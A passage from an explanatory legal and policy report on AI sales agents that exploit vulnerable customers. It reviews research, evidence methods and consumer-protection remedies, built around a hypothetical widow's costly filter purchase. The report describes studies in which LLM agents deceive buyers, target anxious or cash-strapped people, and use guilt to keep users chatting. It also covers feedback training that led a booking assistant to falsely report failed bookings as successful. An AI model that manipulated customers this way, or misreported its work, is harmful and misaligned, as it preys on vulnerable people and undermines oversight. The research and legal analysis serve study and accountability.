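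Rules that don't depend on what an agent or its operator knew may be more useful when both buyer and seller are AI agents. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which sellers could pass off poor goods as good ones. The sellers' agents averaged 45.8 deceptive sales per run when only customer ratings restrained them. When sellers could offer a warranty backed by a deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the deception, deceptive sales fell to 14.0 and both buyers and sellers did better overall.

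The researchers used one older model and only five runs per condition, and the warranty made little difference to deception in a simulated price war. Nobody had to prove what a seller's agent knew, because a buyer could check the goods after buying them. A warranty like this could cover a false claim about what the widow's filter removes from her water, but one against playing on her fear would be much harder to write.

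## Proving that an AI agent exploited a vulnerability

A buyer who claims that an AI agent exploited her fear usually has to prove that the agent used her vulnerability and that this changed her decision.

Not every law requires proof of both facts. Undue influence requires persuasion that overcame a person's free will, and the EU's ban requires a distortion of behaviour, so what the buyer would otherwise have done matters in either case. An American judge can find a contract unconscionable without deciding whether the buyer would have bought the filter anyway. A breach of an ability-to-repay rule can be proved without either fact.

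Researchers can now test the first fact fairly well. They can also show that AI persuasion changes what groups of people choose, but showing that it changed one particular buyer's mind is much harder.

### Comparing customers who differ by one sentence

Jiang and colleagues, whose study includes the airline voucher example, provide the most direct evidence on the first fact. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in areas such as health, insurance and housing. They asked each of 15 models 20 times, without giving it a sales goal, which option it would recommend, and kept a decision only if the model clearly preferred one option. They then made the other option the operator's goal, so a model that promoted it was arguing against its own normal advice.

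Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence. In some pairs, the customer wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now" in one version and said money was not an issue in the other. Other pairs contrasted anxious customers with calm ones, uninformed customers with knowledgeable ones, and customers who had nobody to ask with customers who had family and friends. The models wrote 619,600 replies. Two other models labelled every reply, and two people checked a sample of 300.

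The second version of each message is needed because an agent with a sales goal may use almost anything a customer tells it. It can describe an expensive plan as a saving to a customer who is short of money, or tell a well-off customer that she deserves a treat. Counting the replies that use a customer's remark would not, by itself, distinguish targeting the vulnerable from ordinary salesmanship.

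Jiang and colleagues separate the two with a measure called difference-in-differences. Here is an example with invented figures, which give the share of replies that use the customer's remark to push a sale:

| Customer's remark | No sales goal | Sales goal | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money is tight | 3% | 21% | 18 points |
| Money is not an issue | 1% | 9% | 8 points |

The targeting effect is 18 minus 8, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting across each row removes what the model does without a goal, and then subtracting one row from the other removes its general tendency to turn customers' remarks into sales arguments.

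Of the 15 models tested, 14 pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or financial strain to do so. The nine openly available models pushed the goal in 54.1% of replies when the system prompt plainly stated it, compared with 13.9% when there was no goal. The rate rose to 69.3% when the prompt offered 100 points for each success and asked the model to consider what the customer "believes, wants and fears".

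The table below shows the targeting effects for those nine models under the plain instruction. The last column covers only goals that meant selling the customer something more expensive or faster.

| Customer's remark | All goals | Costlier or faster option |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 6.7 points | 14.5 points |
| Short of money | 10.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Knows little about the subject | −3.4 points | −3.0 points |
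| Has nobody to ask | 0.0 points | 2.7 points |

The negative figures mean that a sales goal raised exploitation less for uninformed customers than for people who said they knew the subject, perhaps because an agent can easily flatter customers about their expertise. The models did not necessarily treat uninformed customers well. One told a customer who knew little about cars that many people in the same situation skip an independent inspection "and feel great about their purchase".

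The agent's tactics varied with what the customer had said. About 70% of the sentences that exploited anxiety offered emotional relief. When a customer had nobody to ask, the agent's most common tactic was to present itself as someone to rely on. The widow in the running case mentioned both anxiety and having nobody to ask, so these two tactics are the first to look for in her transcript.

The models also varied widely. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% under the plain instruction, but was less likely to use money as an argument when the customer was short of it. Gemini-3.6-Flash had targeting effects of 19.4 points for anxiety and 21.6 for money. A retailer therefore can't easily claim that any agent would have behaved as its own did. If it chose a model known to target vulnerable customers, it would also struggle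 to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

The customers in this study were invented and sent only one message each. The goal also always conflicted with the model's normal advice, which won't be true of every sale. Nobody bought anything, so the results cover only what an agent says.

### Detecting exploitation in a transcript

Investigators may have the transcript of a conversation but no access to the model. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to distinguish replies that exploit a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The best programs were right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when they also read the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%. Half of the replies were exploitative, so guessing would have scored 50%.

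Exploitation is less common in practice, so a detector's errors matter more. In a more realistic test, 9.1% of the replies were exploitative. One of the better detectors caught 67% of these, and 65% of its alarms were correct. In 1,000 replies, it would catch about 61 of the 91 exploitative ones, miss 30 and wrongly flag about 32 others. That accuracy is good enough for deciding which conversations a person should read, but an alarm would be weak evidence against an operator in a single case.

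People find the distinction difficult too. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two human reviewers' agreement was 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the goal but only 0.69 on whether it exploited the customer. Opposing experts in a trial could easily disagree about whether the same sentence was exploitative.

The detector made more mistakes with the customers who most needed protection. With the openly available models, it missed 28.6% of the exploitative replies to people short of money, compared with 10.4% of those to people who said money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because kind replies also mention the customer's problem, so they share many words with exploitative ones.

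Detectors also did worse on a vulnerability missing from their training data. The chance that a detector would rank an exploitative reply above an ordinary one fell from 84% to 73%. Grief and dementia were not among the four situations studied, so a detector trained on the study's data might do badly with them.

Showing that an AI agent exploited someone doesn't establish who caused it, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. When the system prompt told the model to hide its goal, detectors still recognised exploitation but could hardly tell whether an operator had caused it. On a sample of 50 such replies, a detector was right 58% of the time and the two reviewers 56% and 66%. Training on examples of hidden goals helped considerably, but reading the system prompt is much more reliable. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register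 their commercial goals, so that an investigator could look them up.

### Whether persuasion changes what people choose

Researchers have to assign people at random to different kinds of agent to find out whether sales talk changes decisions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) did this with 2,012 regular eBook readers. Each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choices would be sponsored about 20% of the time. The chats used five leading models.

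| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with an instruction to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

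Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero. The detection score is the average of these scores.

Moving from a search engine to a chat made little difference by itself. Instructing the AI to persuade people more than doubled the rate at which they chose sponsored books, and only 22.3% of them reported noticing any bias.

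The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, a Neuroscience News article on experiments with more than 2,500 people, reports that warning people about biased writing suggestions also failed to stop the suggestions from shifting their opinions. So an operator that discloses its sales goal can better defend itself against a charge of hidden influence, but its customers may be nearly as easy to steer.

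After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them choose again. In the three groups that had faced persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so most people who had kept their book still wanted it.

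An operator could cite this as evidence that the agent had found people books they liked. It is some evidence, but about two thirds of participants had already preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. People may also stand by a choice because the agent's arguments still seem convincing.

Salvi and colleagues also found that the models' tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. The models chose their tactics in response to each person, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. But it suggests that a reviewer should read what an agent wrote about the alternatives as closely as its praise for the product. In the widow's transcript, one discouraging remark about cheaper filters might matter more than several compliments about the expensive one.

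Choosing a free book is much less serious than borrowing $6,000, and the experiment did not select for vulnerable people. It shows that an AI agent can change choices on a large scale through persuasion, but not how much it would influence someone like the widow.

### When manipulative wording and results diverge

Many of the legal tests can lead a reviewer to look for particular tactics, such as haste or intimidation. But four other studies suggest that the tactics in a transcript do not reliably show whether the agent changed anyone's mind.

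The largest study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), is by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small real bonus on their choice.

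About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and was instructed not to deceive them. For the rest, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

In the policy conversations, the researchers found at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet in most comparisons the two versions were about equally effective at changing what people believed or did. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing with the model.

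Results also varied by subject and country. Both versions of the agent generally beat the cards in finance, but in health, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. India's results differed from those of the other two countries in most comparisons. An operator therefore can't show that its loan agent is safe by testing it on health advice or in another country.

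The study has an important weakness as evidence of manipulation because it used cards, not a neutral agent, as the comparison. Some of the effect in finance may come from people being able to ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues also left the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future research.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that did use a neutral agent. In it, 233 people discussed imaginary financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The neutral agent tried to help, another had a hidden harmful goal, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

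In financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the neutral agent, 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its summary, but both are far below 60%. In emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative agents and 12.8% with the neutral one. The list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched.

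Most people still described the manipulative agents as helpful, including 86.8% of those who discussed money with the agent that had only a hidden goal. The widow's own opinion of the agent would therefore be weak evidence for either side. It was ethically sensible for Sabour and colleagues to screen out people whose physical or mental health put them at risk of distress, but the results therefore provide little evidence about people with dementia or severe anxiety.

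*The Hidden Puppet Master* by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on conversations between 1,035 people and an AI agent. Each person discussed an everyday question with the agent and rated a related belief before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. One general rating of persuasiveness was weakly related to the change in belief, and none of the other scores predicted it.

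They also asked four models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. The predictions were better than chance, but they were off by an average of 14 to 17 points, when the average change in belief was only about 16 points. An expert who claimed to know from the widow's transcript how much the agent had influenced her would need much better evidence than this.

The fourth study concerns companion apps, whose operators often aim to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 goodbye messages to six apps, using another model to write the user's side of each conversation. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, showed no emotional manipulation.

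The researchers then tested five such replies on 1,161 people who had just chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a neutral goodbye, and 3.60 after the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. All five replies kept people talking for longer. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, depending on the reply, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of those who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

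A follow-up experiment found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15, so an agent may not need a long relationship with someone to influence them. This weakens the defence that the agent could not have caused a person's decision without a relationship of trust, though such a relationship still matters to the presumption of undue influence.

In a final experiment, other people thought a company deserved a lawsuit more if its companion begged the user to stay or pretended to grab them. The "one more thing" reply had been the most effective, but people blamed the company no more for it than for a neutral goodbye. A judge or jury might also focus on the most offensive message in a transcript and overlook the most effective one. But the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues measured time and messages, so they don't show whether these replies lead people to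 buy anything.

A company can still deserve blame for tactics that fail, and some laws punish the attempt. But the number of tactics in a transcript and its tone don't prove whether the agent changed the customer's decision. The customer might have agreed without the tactics, and even a polite agent might have influenced the customer.

### How a model can learn whom to target

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) first reported, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training on user feedback can teach a model to pick out susceptible people. They trained small models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most approved of responsible advice, but a few, whose descriptions made them sound gullible or dependent, approved when the model encouraged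 the harmful act.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice, though nobody had instructed it to target anyone. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language barely detected the change because they lacked the cues that triggered the behavior. An operator could run such tests honestly, get good results and still have an agent that harms a small group of customers.

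Attempts to correct the problem sometimes made it subtler. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but started talking users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues also read the reasoning that a trained model wrote before it answered. This reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. If the widow's lawyers obtained similar text from the retailer's agent, they should not expect to find an admission that it exploited her. The retailer should not expect stated concern for her to clear the company either, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

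Jiang and colleagues later found that ordinary commercial models, without any special training, target distress or money worries after a single sentence in the system prompt. Cheng (2026) reports that when someone asks for personal advice, AI models approve of the user's actions 49% more often than people do. Training that rewards agreement could produce this result, though the figure doesn't prove that it did.

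Neither of these later studies trained a model on feedback from real customers, so it is still uncertain whether sales training like Javo's, which rewards messages that came before a purchase, teaches an agent to look for anxious buyers. A developer could test this by sending the model the same paired messages before and after its sales training and comparing the targeting effects.

### From a raised rate to one buyer

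Evidence of how often an agent exploits people is much more useful under some laws than others. Suppose a regulator shows that a retailer's agent exploits anxiety in 20% of its conversations with anxious customers, and that the system prompt causes most of this. That would be strong evidence of a system of conduct under Australian law, which does not require a named victim. Combined with evidence of what the customers then bought, it could also help show that harm is reasonably likely under the EU's ban.

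The same figures do not show that the agent exploited the widow, who might have been in the other 80%. They also do not show that she would have refused if the agent had treated her properly.

A large enough effect can still be evidence about an individual. In a civil case, a claimant normally has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. In the book experiment, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when the chat only placed it first, and 61.2% did when the agent tried to persuade them. Even if 26.8% of the people the agent tried to persuade would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, persuasion must have changed the choice of another 34.4%, who make up 56% of those who chose one. If nothing else is known about a particular buyer who chose a sponsored book after the agent tried to persuade her, persuasion probably changed her choice.

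For the agent that hid its intent, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 34%, which is not enough, so this agent, which was harder to notice, would also be harder to hold responsible.

Some American courts have accepted similar reasoning in cases about toxic chemicals. If exposure to a substance more than doubles the risk of a disease, they accept that it probably caused the illness of a given patient who was exposed. But courts are often reluctant to decide what happened to one person from group figures alone. Figures for buyers of free books may also not apply to the widow. She may have been easier to influence than most people, or she may have arrived already determined to buy that filter.

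### The evidence needed in the widow's case

The widow's lawyers would need several kinds of evidence, and most of it would be in the hands of the retailer or the developer.

| Evidence | What it could help to show |
|---|---|
| The full transcript, with times | What she disclosed, how the agent's arguments changed afterwards and how soon she signed |
| The system prompt and any memory of earlier visits | What the retailer told the agent to do and what the agent already knew about her |
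| The exact model version and its settings | What an expert needs for a faithful re-run |
| Re-runs with one sentence changed | Whether the agent used her vulnerability |
| Re-runs without the sales goal | Whether the retailer's instruction caused this |
| Sales records from similar conversations | Whether replies like these change what customers buy |
| Her first request, searches and past purchases | What she would probably have done otherwise |

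Suppose the agent told her that her worry would stop as soon as she signed. An expert could restore the conversation to the point just before that reply and have the same model write it again. One attempt would prove little, because a language model can give a different answer each time. The expert would need to generate many replies to her actual words and many to a version in which she says she is calm, then repeat both sets without the sales goal. People who did not know which version they were reading would mark the replies that used her state of mind to push the sale.

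These four sets give a difference-in-differences result for this agent. With 200 replies in each set, chance could move the result up or down by as much as 14 points. With 1,000, that margin falls to about 6 points. The extra replies are easy to generate, but people have to mark them.

The method works best for one reply at a time. If the agent had answered differently, the widow's next message might have been different too, and nobody can test what she would have said. An expert could have another model simulate her side of the rest of the conversation, but the retailer would reasonably object that the model may not respond as an 81-year-old woman with cognitive impairment would.

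Re-runs also require the original model. If the developer has retired it, a newer one may be a poor substitute. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini pushed the operator's goal in 66.9% of replies, while the much newer GPT-6.1-sol almost never did. A retailer could demonstrate its current agent in good faith and still mislead the court about the one that spoke to the widow.

The timing in the transcript is the natural place to start in proving the second fact. Her case would be stronger if she had refused twice, read the message about her worry and signed two minutes later, and weaker if her first message had asked for the $6,000 model by name. The terms of the deal are also evidence, since few people who understood them would pay three times the usual price with a loan they couldn't afford.

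The retailer's sales records could add evidence from real purchases. Suppose it changed the system prompt in March, and the share of customers who bought the expensive filter then rose from 4% to 9% among those who mentioned anxiety and from 4% to 5% among the rest. The 1-point rise among the rest is roughly what would have happened anyway, so the new prompt seems to have added 4 points among anxious customers. The retailer could answer that a local scare about tap water had produced more anxious customers that month, and the lawyers would have to check. A trial that randomly assigned customers to the two prompts would be more convincing, and companies that sell these agents already run such trials to measure revenue.

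By the reasoning from the book experiment, a rise from 4% to 9% might suggest that the new prompt caused about half of the purchases by anxious customers, or slightly less after allowing for the rise among everyone else. That would be strong evidence against the retailer's method, but on its own it would fall just short of proving that the prompt caused the widow's purchase. The transcript might supply the remaining evidence she needs.

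The re-runs could also help the retailer. If the agent made the same remark about peace of mind just as often to customers who were calm, it was probably a stock sales line and not a response to her anxiety. She could still argue that it was unfair to use the line on someone who had just described her fear, but she would have lost her best evidence that the agent had singled her out.

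## Bringing a claim or an enforcement action

Even strong evidence won't help the widow until somebody brings a case. She told the agent she had nobody to ask, and the people these laws protect are often the least able to find a lawyer. The main ways to bring a case in California are below.

| Route | Who may use it | What it can achieve | What may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscionability as a defence | The widow, when the lender sues her | A court cancels or reduces the debt | She may have to stop paying first |
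| Suit under state consumer statutes | The widow, alone or on behalf of a class | Refunds and orders to stop; under one statute, also damages and lawyers' fees | An arbitration clause, a ban on class actions |
| Elder abuse suit | The widow or her legal representative | Damages and lawyers' fees; punitive damages in the worst cases | Proof of undue influence or wrongful use, an arbitration clause |
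| State enforcement | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | Refunds, penalties, orders to change the agent | Limited staff, and no duty to take up her case |
| Federal enforcement | The CFPB for the loan, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for the sale | Refunds, orders and sometimes penalties | Few recent CFPB cases, limits on FTC refunds |

The elder abuse suit is probably her best route. If she wins, the court must make the retailer pay her lawyer's reasonable fees, so a lawyer can afford to take a case worth a few thousand dollars. If she loses, the statute doesn't require her to pay the retailer's legal fees.

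### Defending a debt and suing over one

In most American courts, a buyer can use unconscionability as a defence against paying but can't sue under it to get money back, according to *Unconscionability as a Sword*, a note in the California Law Review. The note borrows H. G. Prince's example of two people who buy appliances from door-to-door sellers at outrageous prices. The one who bought on credit can refuse to pay and raise the defence in court, but the one who paid cash has no remedy under the doctrine.

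The widow still owes most of the money, so she is in the better position. But she might have to stop paying and wait for the lender to sue, while interest and fees build up and her credit record suffers. If her defence then failed, she would owe more than before.

The lender might never need to sue. If the agent had signed her up for automatic payments, the money would leave her account every month and she would get no chance to defend herself. A federal court accepted this point in a case about overdraft fees. The bank could take the fees from its customers' accounts, so the court was willing to let the customers sue over unconscionability.

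Treating the doctrine only as a defence also gives sellers little reason to behave well. The contract scholar W. David Slawson called including a doubtful term "a no-lose gamble", because a seller that loses in court is no worse off than if it had left the term out. An operator whose agent sells to thousands of people could easily afford to lose to the few who contest a term.

California offers two ways around this. One is the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which lets buyers sue over an unconscionable term in a sale of goods or services. The widow could use it for the filter, but it is less clear that she could use it for her loan, because some California courts have held that the act doesn't cover credit. The leading case, *Berry v. American Express Publishing*, concerned credit "separate and apart" from any specific purchase. Her loan paid for the filter, so she can reasonably argue that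 *Berry* doesn't apply.

The other way to bring a claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. In its 2018 CashCall decision, the California Supreme Court confirmed that borrowers can use this law to sue over unconscionable loans. CashCall's borrowers obtained their repayment order this way. A private claimant can get refunds and an order to stop the practice, but not damages.

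The FTC's Holder Rule makes it harder for the lender to argue that only the retailer is responsible for what the agent said. When a retailer refers customers to a lender, the loan contract must say that the borrower can raise against the lender any claim or defence she has against the retailer. She can recover from the lender up to the amount she has paid on the loan, and she can use the retailer's misconduct as a reason not to pay the rest.

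### Arbitration and small losses

The retailer's terms may well forbid customers to join a class action and require them to use arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. Such clauses have been hard to escape since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011).

Vincent and Liza Concepcion signed up for a mobile phone service advertised as including a free phone, then had to pay $30.22 in tax on it. They sued for false advertising, and their claim became part of a proposed class action. Under California law at the time, a ban on class actions in a standard consumer contract was unconscionable if the company had allegedly cheated many people out of small sums. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode this rule.

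AT&T's clause promised at least $7,500 to any customer who won more from an arbitrator than AT&T's last settlement offer. Even so, few people will start a case over $30, and fewer still if they don't realise that anyone misled them. The average order in the field experiment by Fang and colleagues was about $27, so many of the losses an AI sales agent causes could be about this size. A class waiver stops customers from sharing the cost of a lawyer and an expert, as they could in a class action.

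The widow's claim is large enough to pursue alone, and an arbitrator can apply the elder abuse statute as a judge can. But she would have difficulty getting the evidence she needs, namely the system prompt, the original model and the retailer's sales records, because arbitrators often allow less disclosure of documents than courts do. Arbitration is also usually private, so the next customer's lawyer might never learn what the agent had done.

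She could try to defeat the arbitration clause itself. *Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense* argues that the Supreme Court left this option open in *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), a nursing home case. On this reading, *Concepcion* rejected a broad public policy that California had labelled unconscionability, but *Marmet* still allows a claim of real injustice to the particular parties.

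The widow's circumstances fit that reading much better than the Concepcions' tax bill did. But she would have to show that the arbitration clause itself was unfair. If she argued only that the whole sale was unfair, the arbitrator would normally decide that question.

### What public authorities can do

An attorney general doesn't need a customer's permission to sue and isn't bound by an arbitration clause the customer signed. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and up to $2,500 more if the victim is a senior citizen. If an AI agent used the same unlawful tactic on 1,000 older customers, and the court counted one violation per customer, the maximum would be $5 million, which can justify a public case even if each customer lost very little.

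Some states also let their attorneys general sue directly over unconscionable conduct. In February 2026 Kansas sued a tree-trimming company over alleged "aggressive, deceptive, and unconscionable" door-to-door selling to elderly residents, according to the Kansas Attorney General's *News Releases* (2026). The sellers were human, but the Kansas statute would apply well to the widow's sale. Under it, courts must consider whether the seller took advantage of a customer's inability to protect her interests, whether the price grossly exceeded that of similar goods, and whether she had any reasonable prospect of paying in full.

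Federal agencies currently offer less. The CFPB can pursue the lender, but it now brings few cases. Borrowers can't themselves sue under the federal ban on abusive practices, but state attorneys general can enforce it against many lenders, even when the CFPB is inactive. The FTC can act against the retailer, but since a 2021 Supreme Court decision it has often had to use a slower procedure to obtain refunds.

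New laws on AI may depend on public enforcement too. The Iowa Legislature's *Chapter 1068* (2026) covers conversational AI services from July 2027. It lets the attorney general seek penalties of $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator. Users have no right to sue under it, and a developer isn't liable solely because someone else built a service on its model. A large operator might treat the capped penalty as a business expense.

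### The suits against chatbot companies

State attorneys general have begun to use consumer protection law against AI companies on a large scale. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the chatbot exploits children's "inability to distinguish between real and artificial ‘friends.’" Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template for other states.

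Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against the company on 14 October. Texas followed that month, as Law360 reported in *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California and Oregon sued in November. Oregon is seeking at least $2 billion in damages, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

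These cases are mostly about safety claims and harm to children, not exploitative selling. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge in the October suits is making unfounded claims that the products were safe. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. Financial harm comes up only in passing, with poor tax advice as one example. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes similar safety accusations in California's case.

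Some of the allegations come closer to exploitation. The October suits cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and makes them dependent. One of Arizona's counts accuses the company of hiding these features from consumers, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. Iowa also alleges harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties.

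Florida makes the fullest use of unconscionability law. A separate count for unconscionable acts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the test from *Williams v. Walker-Thomas*. For the procedural part of the test, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's terms are take-it-or-leave-it and give users no reasonable chance to understand how the product works. For the substantive part, it alleges that OpenAI misleads people about safety and lacks adequate safeguards.

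The second allegation is hard to sustain because Florida objects to how the product behaves, not to the terms of a deal. If a court accepts it, the ruling could help regulators challenge an AI agent that charges fair prices but pressures people too hard. The state seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair.

Florida's case against OpenAI and its chief executive is still at an early stage. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida asked for a temporary injunction later that month (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*).

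The FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025. In October 2026 it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands, each more than 50 pages long, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Zweifel-Keegan's account of the demands doesn't mention selling.

In a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into its product and that no system can be perfect, and it asked for policies covering the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that the complaints may rest entirely on events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that the current version may be no less dangerous.

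In a private suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A retailer would find that defence harder to use, because the widow is harmed by buying the filter, which is what the retailer wants its customers to do, whereas a chatbot company doesn't want its users to commit crimes.

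Winning a case doesn't guarantee payment, because the defendant may be insolvent. Character Technologies is now in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general have filed a notice in the proceedings, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general want protections in any sale of the company's assets, which include private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. If the widow's retailer failed, its creditors might get more money from her chat log than she would get from her claim. A buyer could acquire a list of anxious customers and the evidence of how the retailer had treated them.

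### Cases closer to selling

The nearest well-known decision is probably *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from an online small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot told a traveller whose grandmother had just died that they could book at once and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada then refused the refund. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

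The traveller in *Moffatt* was grieving, but won because the information was wrong, without having to prove exploitation. The case would help the widow if the agent had misstated the price or the loan terms, but much less if everything it wrote was true. It also shows that a claim over a few hundred dollars is practical when the tribunal is cheap and easy to reach.

In 2025 the FTC also sued Air AI, which claimed that its AI sales agents could replace human sales staff. The alleged victims were the businesses that bought the software. The complaint concerned Air AI's promises about earnings and refunds, not how the software treated those businesses' customers.

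### The free speech defence

A retailer could argue that the US First Amendment protects what its agent writes. Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia*, the 2025 case over a teenager's suicide. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

Even if an agent's replies count as speech, sales talk gets weaker protection than political or artistic speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), misleading commercial speech and offers of illegal deals get no protection. A state can restrict other commercial speech if the restriction directly serves a substantial state interest and is no broader than necessary.

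Two Supreme Court cases on selling in person suggest where the limits might be. In *Ohralik* (1978), a lawyer visited an 18-year-old who was in hospital, in traction after a car accident, to offer to represent her. The Court upheld his punishment without requiring proof that he had harmed her, because personal pressure on someone in that condition was dangerous enough. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants approaching business clients in person, because the state had no real evidence of harm and the clients could protect their own interests.

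A rule that an agent must stop urging a purchase after a customer says she can't follow the paperwork resembles the one in *Ohralik*. A rule against selling to anyone over 75 would be more like Florida's ban, because it would cover many customers who need no protection. A chat falls between a personal visit and a letter. The Court has treated letters as less threatening because the reader can throw them away. The widow could similarly close the chat window, but until she did, the agent could answer every objection immediately, as a visitor could.

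Operators can make a serious case that customers have an interest in hearing about products, that a business shouldn't lose its rights because it speaks through software, and that a vague standard may make companies avoid truthful, useful sales talk. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to tailor their marketing. An operator could cite it against a rule that singles out marketers and bars them from using what a customer has told them. However, the marketers in *Sorrell* were addressing doctors, who are much better able to judge a sales pitch than a confused customer is.

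But most of the laws in the widow's case let a court undo a deal or compensate her for it, rather than banning any words. Courts have long set aside contracts made through undue influence without treating this as censorship. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty of its own to protect, which also weakens the free speech defence, although the retailer does have liberty to protect. The defence would probably fail against a claim to cancel the widow's contract, but it would have a better chance against an order dictating how an agent must talk to all its customers.

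### Persuasion that leads to no sale

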